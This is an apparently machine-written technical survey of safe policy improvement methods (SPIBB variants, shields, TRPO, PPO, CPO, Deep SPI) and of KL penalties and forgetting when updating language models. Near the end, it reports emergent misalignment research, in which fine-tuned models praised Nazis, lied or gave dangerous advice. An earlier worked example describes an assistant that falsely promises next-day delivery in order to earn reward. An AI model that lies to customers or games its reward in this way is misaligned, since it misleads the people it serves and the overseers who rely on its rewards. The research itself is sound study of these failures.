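sum over actions of (error of the action × change in its probability) ≤ ε

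where the error shrinks as the number of examples grows, and changes count as positive in either direction. The policy can then make large changes to well-documented actions or small changes to poorly documented ones.

The damaged-item example shows the effect when the error is 1 divided by the square root of the number of examples and ε is 0.1. Soft-SPIBB gets the highest estimated gain by moving probability from the replacement to the voucher. Each percentage point moved uses up some of the budget for the decrease and some for the increase, and the budget runs out after 16 points. The resulting probabilities are 0.34 for the replacement, 0.30 for the partial refund and 0.36 for the voucher. If the voucher's high estimate was a fluke and it is really worth £0.50, the average profit falls from £1.02 to £0.94, but the budget keeps the loss from being larger.

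Nadjahi and colleagues reported that their method was safer and better on average than SPIBB, and they published a safety theorem for it. The theorem assumes a limit on how fast uncertainty grows from one step to the next. The expected error at the next step must be at most K times the error at the present step, for some constant K smaller than 1/γ. If γ = 0.95, the error can grow by at most about 5% per step.

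Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails even in a simple environment. The starting state has one available action, which leads with equal probability to one of n final states. If the logs contain 100 visits to the start and there are two final states, each final state has about 50 visits. The error at the start is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.10, and the error at the final states to 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, which is 41% higher. With n final states, the average error grows by a factor of at least √n, however much data the logs contain. Two final states are enough to break the assumption for any γ above 0.71. The assumption fails because the data are divided among more states as paths branch, so the next state usually has fewer logged visits than the current one. Scholl and colleagues also looked for baselines and datasets that satisfied the assumption in random environments, and found none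 for any γ above 0.6.

The counterexample refutes the proof and so leaves Soft-SPIBB without its guarantee. It does not show that Soft-SPIBB does any harm, because the example allows only one action and the new policy must therefore be identical to the baseline. Soft-SPIBB still did well in tests by Scholl and colleagues, beating both versions of SPIBB in the worst 1% of runs.

To restore a guarantee, Scholl and colleagues used another theorem from the same 2019 paper. It requires the new policy to satisfy the budget and also to be "advantageous", meaning that in every state its choices must be at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to the baseline's estimated action values. This theorem also needed correcting, because the original calculated these values from the estimated model, but the statistical inequality in the proof applies to averages of independent observations.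 Scholl and colleagues therefore averaged the returns that followed each action in the logs. The repaired algorithm loses at most ε·G_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible size of a single return.

In tests, the repaired algorithm did slightly worse than the original. The best performer in the SPIBB family was another new variant, which counts only increases in probability against the budget and has no proof of safety. Π≤b-SPIBB, which also lacks a guarantee, had likewise done better than the standard version.

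### How much data the guarantee needs

Scholl and colleagues asked how large N∧ would have to be on Wet Chicken for the SPIBB theorem to give a meaningful guarantee. The task has 25 states and 5 actions, with γ = 0.95 and V_max of about 20. They set δ to 0.05 and allowed a loss of 8 points. Solving the theorem's formula for N∧, and leaving out the estimated gain because nobody knows it in advance, gives

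N∧ = 32·V_max² × ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ) / [ζ²·(1 − γ)²]

They report a result of 1,832,114 examples per pair. Their printed formula omits the square on V_max. With the square and a V_max of exactly 20, the result is about 2.07 million. The published figure corresponds to a V_max of about 18.8, so the two results are consistent if 20 was rounded.

Even this much data would support only a weak guarantee. The baseline in Scholl and colleagues' test scored 29.5, so a loss of 8 points would leave 21.5, just above the 20.7 scored by choosing actions at random. They left SPIBB out of the rest of the test because it would have returned the baseline unless the logs contained far more than 10 million steps.

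Researchers use far smaller thresholds in practice. With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05 in the gridworld, the theorem bounds the loss at about 128 minus the estimated gain, although performance can only range from 0 to 1. SPIBB's good results there are evidence that the method works on such tasks, but the theorem did not guarantee them.

The shop would also need far more data than it could collect. Suppose it described its conversations with 100 states and four replies, and wanted ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. Returns between 0 and 1 lie within 0.5 of their midpoint, so V_max can be 0.5. The formula then requires about 630 million examples of each reply in each state. At 50,000 conversations a month, collecting enough examples of one reply in one state would take more than a thousand years, even if every conversation included one.

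Scholl and colleagues tested the repaired Soft-SPIBB and DUIPI with settings at which the guarantees should hold in at least 99% of runs. One version of Soft-SPIBB calculated each action's error from its number of examples alone, and the other also used how much the observed returns varied. This table gives the average score over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, along with DUIPI's guaranteed score. The guaranteed score for both versions of Soft-SPIBB was 21.5 throughout.

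| Steps in the logs | Soft-SPIBB, counts only | Soft-SPIBB, counts and variation | DUIPI | DUIPI's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

All the guarantees held in every run, which suggests that they were looser than necessary. Neither version of Soft-SPIBB improved much on the baseline's 29.5 until the logs contained hundreds of thousands of steps, even though the task has only 125 state-action pairs. Halving ε would have raised their guaranteed score to 25.5, but it reduced the worst-case scores at a million steps to 30.9 and 33.2.

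DUIPI looks much better with large datasets, and its guarantee comes close to its actual performance. But nobody has proved that the approximations behind the guarantee are safe. DUIPI treats errors about different state-action pairs as unrelated and assumes that the uncertainty about each value follows a bell curve. Raising the required confidence from 99% to 99.9% lowered its worst-case score at 500,000 steps from 37.7 to 35.4. At 99.9% confidence and with less data, it made no real improvement on the baseline.

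### Reducing the data requirement

Some of the requirement comes from loose steps in the proofs. Laroche and colleagues conjectured that a factor of two in their proof is unnecessary. Removing it would cut N∧ by three-quarters, to about 520,000 on Wet Chicken.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed a larger source of waste, the theorem's factor of 2^|S|, which allows for an action that might lead to any state. Their proof replaces each such action with a series of two-outcome steps, in which the system either goes to the first state or doesn't, then either goes to the second or doesn't, and so on. The series gives the same overall probabilities, but each step is easier to estimate. This changes the logarithm in the formula to ln(8·|S|²·|A|² / δ), so the requirement no longer grows in proportion to the number of states. The transformation appears only in the proof,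 so the SPIBB algorithm stays the same.

On Wet Chicken, the new formula reduces N∧ from 2.07 million to about 1.18 million, and a second bound in the same paper reduces it to roughly 870,000. The reduction grows with the number of states. For example, the shop's wait would fall from a thousand years to about 230. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is still impractical. They calculate that, in an environment with 100 states and four actions, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence still takes more than 10 million examples per state-action pair.

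They therefore tested the practical effect indirectly. They ran SPIBB with an ordinary threshold, calculated the loss that the old theorem would permit, and found the lower threshold at which their own theorem permits the same loss. In the gridworld, the lower threshold let SPIBB start improving on the baseline with about half as much data, though the permitted loss was no smaller.

Another way to save data is to use what people already know about the environment. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the examples of pairs that are known to follow the same probabilities. On an icy grid, for instance, the chance of slipping might be the same on every square. If the shop knows that its courier finds lost parcels at the same rate whichever language the customer writes in, it can count English and Spanish cases together.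 They also discard an action before training if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some alternative. In several simulated tasks, one or other of these techniques cut the data needed by a factor of about 100.

Pooling also means that an error in a shared estimate affects many pairs at once. In three of the five tasks, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than they did with ordinary SPIBB. Raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 mostly fixed this in one of those tasks. Engelen and colleagues point out that every drop was within the permitted loss, but in a task where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, that loss was about 2,895 points, which is too large to be reassuring.

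The algorithm in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2025) departs from the baseline only at "decision points", which are states that the logs cover densely. It uses data from other states only to help estimate what follows a decision. Its guarantee depends on the number of examples at the decision points, not on the size of the environment. This suits the shop if a few common complaints account for most of its conversations, because a long list of rare situations no longer weakens the guarantee for the common ones. The policy would not improve in those rare situations.

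### Shielding the baseline

Galesloot and colleagues build their shields from the same logs, to stop the restricting methods from copying the baseline's dangerous behaviour. They calculate an interval around the estimated probability of each possible transition, extending √[ln(2/δ_T) / (2N)] in each direction, where N is the number of examples of the state-action pair and δ_T is that transition's share of the allowed error rate. They then assume the worst probabilities within the intervals and calculate the chance that each action leads to the goal without passing through a forbidden state. The shield removes any action whose chance of failure is too high.

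With δ_T = 0.001, the interval extends about 0.10 either side of the estimate for the 400 replacements, 0.25 for the 60 partial refunds and more than 1 for the three vouchers. The voucher interval is too wide to rule out any probability. If offering a voucher could lead directly to a forbidden state, the shield will remove that action until the logs contain more evidence.

The shield applies to the baseline as well as to the new policy. It splits a removed action's probability equally among the remaining actions, so removing the voucher changes the baseline to 0.6 for the replacement and 0.4 for the partial refund. SPIBB then moves all the probability to the partial refund. The shield removes a rare action because nobody can yet show that it is safe, whereas the Π≤b variant drops one because its estimated value is low.

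Shields helped most when data were scarce. As the datasets grew, the intervals narrowed and the shield allowed more of the baseline's risky actions, so the shielded baseline got worse in some tasks. The shield's guarantee holds only if the possible transitions are known and every state has at least one action that the shield allows. If a state has no such action, the implementation keeps the least risky actions, and the guarantee no longer applies.

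The risk limit applies in each state regardless of the risks already taken. If the limit is 20%, a policy could take a 20% risk twice in an episode, which would give it a 36% overall chance of failure.

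## Limiting how far one update can move the policy

SPIBB allows a policy to change completely wherever the logs contain enough examples. A step limit restricts how far the new policy's probabilities can move from the old one's, however many examples there are. This doesn't require counting state-action pairs, so engineers can use it with a neural network even when the same state almost never recurs.

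### Where the gain from an update comes from

The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it once and then following the old policy, minus the expected return from following the old policy throughout. If the old assistant solves 71% of a certain kind of case, but 80% when it opens with a particular reply, that reply has an advantage of 0.09.

Kakade and Langford proved an exact formula for the effect of an update, which researchers call the performance difference lemma:

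performance of new − performance of old = sum over states of (new policy's visits to the state × average advantage of its choices there)

Visits are discounted by a factor of γ per step. In the proof, the advantage at each step is the expected reward plus the discounted old value of the next state, minus the old value of the present state. Summing the discounted advantages over a conversation cancels the old values of all later states, leaving the new policy's return minus the old value of the starting state.

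Suppose the shop's assistant hands 90% of angry customers to a person, which solves 70% of their cases. It keeps the other 10% and asks for the order number, which solves 80%, so its overall success rate is 71%. A candidate keeps every angry customer and offers a voucher, which solves only 30%. Keeping the customer has an advantage of 0.80 − 0.71 = 0.09, and offering the voucher has an advantage of 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. Ignoring discounting, the lemma gives a change of 0.09 − 0.50 = −0.41, which matches the fall from 71% to 30%.

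Before release, the shop doesn't know how often the candidate will visit each state, so it can use the old policy's visit frequencies from the logs instead. The resulting estimate is called the surrogate. Only 10% of angry customers reached the later message under the old policy, so the surrogate is 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.50 = +0.04. This is a predicted gain of four points, but the update actually causes a loss of 41 points.

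### Taking a small step towards the candidate

The surrogate becomes accurate when the two policies are similar, because they then visit similar states. Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, therefore mixes the candidate with the old policy:

new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × candidate

In the example, the mixture changes the success rate by 0.04α − 0.45α². The first term is the gain the surrogate predicts. The second term appears because a larger α both keeps more customers and offers more of them a voucher. With α = 0.05 the rate rises by about 0.0009, with α = 0.2 it falls by 0.01, and with α = 1 it falls by 0.41.

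Kakade and Langford proved a lower limit of the same shape for any MDP:

change in performance ≥ [α / (1 − γ)] × [A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

Here A is the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of its average advantage in any one state. If A is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the recommended step is α = (1 − γ)A/4, which guarantees a gain of at least A²/8. With γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the policy moves 1/4,000 of the way to the candidate and gains at least 0.00125.

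The full algorithm estimates A from new samples before each update and stops when the estimate is too small to trust. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update it makes is an improvement. However, its episodes must start from a chosen mix of states, which should include rare ones. This is possible in a simulator but not with a month of logs. The algorithm also measures improvement on that mix, and Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update cannot always improve performance on both the chosen mix and the real one. The shop's actual customers could therefore get worse service after a guaranteed improvement.

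### The bound behind TRPO

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, since the system would have to keep every earlier network in order to mix them. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies by replacing α with a measure of the distance between them. One such measure is the KL divergence, which in a single state is the sum over actions of

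old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

For late parcels, the shop's baseline gives 90% to tracing, 9% to handing over and 1% to a refund. Moving 4.6 percentage points from tracing to handing over produces a KL divergence of about 0.01. The bound is

performance of new ≥ performance predicted by the surrogate − C × KL, where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

KL is the divergence in the state where the two policies differ most, and ε is now the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time the new policy departs from the old one in an episode, and goes wrong only after that. Its error therefore depends on two or more departures, which is why the penalty grows with the square of the change in probabilities. (KL itself grows roughly with that square.)

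With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, C is 4 × 0.1 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 3,960, so a KL divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 39.6. If the reward is at most 1 per step, returns cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the penalty is about two-fifths of the maximum return.

The surrogate's predicted gain cannot be large enough to offset this. With a KL divergence of at most 0.01 in every state, at most about 7% of the probability can move between actions, which limits the predicted gain to about 1.4 points. For the bound to guarantee any improvement, the divergence must be below about 0.000013. In the late-parcel case, that means moving no more than 0.14 percentage points of probability from tracing to handing over. The divergence limit does not depend on ε, because the largest possible gain and the penalty are both proportional to ε.

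Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical penalty would lead to "prohibitively small steps". The steps shrink further as the discount factor γ rises. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the radius of the proven region as (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is zero when γ = 1, so the theory then allows no change to the policy. For language models that learn over long sequences, *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the classical bounds vacuous and derives tighter ones.

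### What TRPO does in practice

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence below a fixed limit, which Schulman and colleagues set at 0.01 for their simulated robots. The limit applies to the average divergence over the visited states, because enforcing it in every state is impractical. TRPO also treats the estimated advantages as correct.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" tested TRPO on simulated robots, which learned to swim, hop and walk. With a similar method that used a fixed penalty instead of a limit on KL divergence, they never learned to hop or walk forwards. TRPO tended to improve the policy steadily even though it departs from the theory, so the limit is useful in practice despite providing almost no guarantees.

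Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later proved a bound for the average limit that TRPO actually uses. An exact update can reduce performance by at most

√(2 × KL limit) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest size of the new policy's average advantage in any one state. With a limit of 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is 140 points on a scale of 100.

A limit on the average KL divergence can also allow a large change for a small group. If the update affects only 1% of conversations, the assistant could cut the probability of tracing from 90% to 24% in those conversations, raise the probability of handing over by the same amount, and still have an average KL divergence of 0.01.

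### Why PPO's clipping is not a firm limit

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and other colleagues introduced in 2017, is simpler and much more widely used. It looks at the importance weight of each sampled action, meaning its new probability divided by its old one. For each sample, PPO maximises the smaller of two quantities:

weight × advantage, and (weight limited to between 0.8 and 1.2) × advantage

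The ratio of an action's new probability to its old one is commonly clipped to the range 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old policy hands over with a probability of 9%. If handing over has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 10.8% does not increase the objective any further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of cutting the probability below 7.2%.

Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it doesn't pull the policy back. All the probabilities depend on the same network, so learning from one conversation can push the weights in another out of range. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies this lack of a corrective force as the reason PPO can leave its intended region, and cites earlier work that recorded weights as high as 40. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that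 clipping also has no effect on the first step of each update, because every weight starts at exactly 1. The size of that step therefore depends on the optimiser's settings.

Clipping also leaves out actions that do not appear in the sample, as *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Suppose the sample contains no refunds for late parcels, and the update cuts their probability from 1% to one in a million and adds the difference to the probability of handing over. The weights are 1 for tracing and 1.11 for handing over, both within the clipping range, yet the KL divergence is 0.08, eight times the limit Schulman and colleagues used. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) calls this the unbounded KL problem. Xie and colleagues add that the extreme case concerns a single data point, and that keeping the weights close to 1 across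 a large enough batch limits the average change.

Engstrom and colleagues measured what happens in training. On a simulated humanoid robot, PPO's largest weights consistently exceeded the clipping range, though the average KL divergence stayed low when the settings were well tuned. They also tested how much clipping contributed to PPO's scores. The standard PPO code includes details that have little to do with the method itself, such as rescaling rewards and gradually reducing the learning rate. They added such details to TRPO, removed them from PPO, and in another version kept them but removed the clipping:

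| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the extra details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the extra details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with extra details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extra details generally mattered more than the choice between TRPO and PPO, and PPO without clipping did nearly as well as the full version on two of the three tasks. Step size may still matter, though. The best learning rates that Engstrom and colleagues found for the unclipped version were a fifth of PPO's or less, so slower learning may have limited how far each update moved the policy, as clipping is meant to do.

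In language models, clipping can also restrict small changes in probability while allowing large ones. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a token (a word or part of a word) whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1%. Its weight is 100, far outside the clipping range, although its probability has risen by only about one percentage point. A token whose probability falls from 99% to 80% has a weight of 0.81, so PPO does not clip it, despite the 19-point drop.

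Later methods add the missing penalty for moving too far. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* penalises the KL divergence once it passes a threshold. Xie and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the weight's distance from 1, so the best value for each sample lies exactly at the edge of the range and going beyond it lowers the objective. A simpler remedy is to measure the KL divergence during training and stop when it gets too high, which *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes as common in modern implementations. Many language-model developers also penalise distance from an earlier model.

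Despite these gaps, PPO has trained stably on a wide variety of tasks, as *Mirror Learning* (2022) emphasises. TRPO and PPO normally collect fresh data after each update, which gives them a chance to recover from a bad one. A shop that trains only on September's logs has no such chance. Those logs describe only the states that the September policy visited, so the shop should measure how far each updated policy has moved from that one.

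### Adding a separate limit on harm

A small change can still increase a particular harm. Achiam and colleagues' method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), therefore gives the harm its own limit. It works on a constrained MDP, which records a cost as well as a reward at each step:

maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The shop could assign a cost of 1 to each wrongly refused refund and set d at 0.01 per conversation, without having to decide how many solved cases one wrongful refusal is worth.

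The usual way to solve such a problem is its Lagrangian form, which maximises

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

and adjusts the price λ during training. If the cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls, though never below zero. Suppose λ starts at 0 and increases after each update by 10 times the excess cost. If the assistant wrongly refuses refunds in 1.5% of conversations, λ rises by 0.05 per update. If each wrongful refusal also adds 0.2 to the reward, because customers confirm the case to end the conversation, refusing remains profitable until λ passes 0.2. The policy breaks the limit throughout that time. *CSPO* (2026) reports that Lagrangian methods often overshoot the limit and oscillate around it, because the price and the policy adjust at different speeds.

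CPO instead recalculates the penalty weight at every update. It estimates how the update will change the reward and the constrained quantity, finds the step with the highest estimated reward within both the constraint and the KL limit, and then shrinks that step until the estimates satisfy both. If no step can satisfy the constraint, CPO makes an update that only reduces the constrained quantity.

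Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots. Some were rewarded for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area, and others collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a method that adjusted λ gradually often overshot or overcorrected. In one task, the gradual method's cost jumped when the robot learned to run, because λ rose too slowly. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its size. In the same task, a penalty of 1 led to huge costs, and a penalty of 5 produced a robot that never earned any reward.

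However, CPO's guarantee also allows the cost to exceed its limit, d. The maximum excess has the same formula as TRPO's worst loss, so with the earlier numbers it would be 140. Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety factor, and in most of their tests they added the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state to the cost. In later experiments, *SteinGate* (2026) found that CPO's costs stayed close to or above the limit and often exceeded it during training.

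In stricter tests, greater safety can mean much less reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared methods on tasks with hard safety constraints. On the Point Goal task, CPO had a safety probability of 0.86 but a reward score of −1.3, while a Lagrangian version of PPO scored 1.3 with a safety probability of only 0.47. The paper's own method scored 1.6 with a safety probability of 0.68. None of the three was safe enough to rule out an action that must never happen, which would still require a shield.

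### Deep SPI

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2026) combines a step limit with a learned model of the environment. For every action in every state, the new probability divided by the old one must lie between 2 − M and M, where M is between 1 and 2. With M = 1.2, the range is the same as PPO's, but the limit also applies to actions that never appear in the sample. In one update, a 1% refund probability could fall to 0.8% but no lower. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the advantages are exact, repeated updates within this range never make the policy worse and eventually reach the best possible one.

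The method also trains a world model, a simulator that predicts rewards and next states from a compressed representation of each situation. The model may be badly wrong about an angry customer's fifth message while its average error stays low, because the logs contain almost no such messages. The representation may also merge two situations that turned out equally well only because the old policy treated them alike. For example, if the old policy traced both late and misaddressed parcels with equal success, the representation may not distinguish them, and a new policy that sends replacements may then send some to the wrong addresses.

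To control these errors, Delgrange and colleagues measure two losses on the old policy's data. The reward loss L_R is the average error in predicted rewards, and the transition loss L_P is the average distance between predicted and actual next states. They prove that the true gain is at least the gain predicted by the world model minus

ζ = average episode length × (L_R/γ + K × L_P) × [1/(1/M − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)]

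where M is now the largest ratio in the update and K reflects how sharply values vary across the representation. More accurate models and smaller steps both reduce ζ.

The theorem applies only if M is below 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the shop could raise a 9% handover probability to at most 9.47%. Even with conversations that last five steps on average, an M of 1.02, a perfect transition model and reward predictions that are off by 0.001 on average, ζ is about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, no probability could rise by more than about 1% of its value, whereas PPO's usual range allows 20%.

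The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, uses PPO's clipped objective instead of strictly enforcing the ratio limit, which is much harder. It also subtracts the model's errors from the advantage, so clipping reduces the incentive for large changes to the representation as well. In a small maze designed to show the merging problem, PPO gave two different cells the same representation and earned a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI represented them differently and earned about 8.

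Delgrange and colleagues then tested the algorithm on 57 Atari games, with added randomness such as a 30% chance of repeating the previous action. DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and DeepMDP, a method that trains a similar model without limiting its effect on the policy. Its transition predictions were also more accurate than DeepMDP's. These scores show that DeepSPI is a good training method, but they don't measure how often an individual update made a policy worse. DreamSPI, a variant that learns its policy from the world model's simulated games, relies more directly on the theorem about predicted gains. It made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than PPO's and DeepMDP's.

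### What a step limit lets through

A step limit restricts well-supported changes and flukes equally. In the damaged-item example, SPIBB left the voucher's probability at 20% because the logs contained only three examples. A KL limit of 0.01 would let training raise it to about 26%. If a voucher is really worth £0.50, that change lowers average profit from £1.02 to £0.98 per customer. The limit prevents most of the damage that ordinary training would do, but it still allows a harmful change.

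A step limit doesn't correct a mistaken reward either. Suppose the assistant can tell customers that a late parcel will arrive tomorrow, whether or not it will. Many customers confirm that the problem is solved, and the shop records a reward of 1 before they discover that the parcel hasn't come. The reply then has a large positive advantage. An update that raises its probability from 9% to 13.6% can satisfy the KL limit and increase the recorded reward, while about 50% more customers receive the false promise.

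## Updating language models without losing earlier behaviour

Suppose the shop replaces its list of prepared replies with a language model that writes each reply. The same reply almost never recurs, so the shop can no longer count past examples of it, which SPIBB requires. Instead, developers of language models often penalize the updated model for moving away from an earlier version.

### The KL penalty

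In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to earn high scores from it. The usual objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The reference policy is usually the model at the start of this round of training, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from it. The divergence is the sum over responses of new probability × ln(new probability / reference probability). TRPO swaps the two policies in its divergence.

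This objective has an exact solution, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use to analyse how models change. For each prompt,

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 5% of the reference model's responses to a complaint offer a replacement by courier, and these responses receive 0.2 more reward than all the others. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies their weight by exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4. The courier offer then has a weight of 0.05 × 7.4 ≈ 0.37 and everything else has 0.95, so the offer's new probability is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.95) ≈ 28%. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.28 × ln(0.28/0.05) + 0.72 × ln(0.72/0.95) ≈ 0.28. The offer's probability would rise to only 7% with β = 0.5, and to 74% with β = 0.05.

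As with TRPO's limit, averaging over prompts can hide this change. If the complaint accounts for 1% of prompts and nothing else changes, the average KL is only about 0.003.

The formula also makes it hard for training to introduce new responses. If the reference model gives a response once in a million times, the same reward advantage raises it to about seven in a million. This blocks many strange responses, but also useful ones that the reference model hardly ever gave.

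### KL divergence and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much forgetting two training methods cause. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers from another source. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. The researchers trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

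Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only with substantial losses, which were steepest in mathematics. Larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, did not improve this trade-off.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. In an image-recognition experiment small enough to allow hundreds of training runs, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Curves based on how much the network's weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

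The image experiment also shows why reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. The network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture, so for a picture of a 4 it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. If it starts with a probability of 16% on each even digit and 4% on each odd one, reinforcement learning scales up the correct answers it already gives to 20% each, a KL of ln(0.20/0.16) ≈ 0.22. Supervised examples that label every even picture 0 raise that digit to 100%, a KL of ln(1/0.16) ≈ 1.83, although both networks are now always right. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels to keep KL as low as possible, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

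Chen and colleagues confirmed the advantage of reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. The advantage came from the model learning from its own current answers. With supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot much less when it generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes less compute than full reinforcement learning.

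A harder test produced much more forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in succession: medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO, in the table below, are relatives of PPO that compare several answers to the same prompt. The first column of figures gives the model's accuracy on each task right after it learned that task, averaged across the five, and the second gives its average accuracy across the same tasks after it had learned them all.

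| Training method | Just after each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but GSPO lost 14 points. The KL penalty improved the final result here, though not consistently across the three model sizes that Luo and colleagues tried. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that the standard penalty had only a modest effect.

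Luo and colleagues attribute this to where developers measure the penalty. Training computes KL on prompts from the new task, but forgetting is a change in behaviour on the old ones. If the shop trains its model on parcel complaints, a small KL on those complaints doesn't show that its answers about refunds have stayed the same. Luo and colleagues prove a bound that uses the old prompts instead:

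loss on the old task ≤ reward range × √(response length × KL per token / 2)

For responses of 200 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.0001 per token on the old prompts limits the drop in average reward to 0.1. KL on new prompts is a good substitute only when the new and old tasks are similar enough.

Continual Policy Optimization does not need the old prompts. After each task, it marks the weights that changed the most and penalises further changes to them. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. Total weight change may therefore be a poor predictor of forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, even though changes to particular weights matter a great deal.

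Even where KL divergence tracks the average loss, it may not identify which correct answers will become wrong, known as negative flips. In Sheng and Lu's tests on real model updates, the new model's confidence in its answer best predicted negative flips on multiple-choice questions. KL and related measures added information most often on programming and harder mathematics, but no measure was best for every update.

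### Narrow training with broad effects

An update can also change behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to its training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had preregistered.

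Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each one twice on flawed code and twice on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant effect in both runs. On a ten-point alignment scale, the flawed code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 3.1 and 4.4 points more than the secure code did, and Qwen3-235B's by 1.0 and 1.2. Three other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, showed a significant effect in only one run, and the remaining seven showed none.

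Smaller models can also develop emergent misalignment, however. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured a rate of only 4% after training Qwen 2.5 7B on flawed code, but 20% to 26% after training it on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a pattern of internal activity corresponding to a "toxic persona" had become stronger in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The OpenAI team also produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers.

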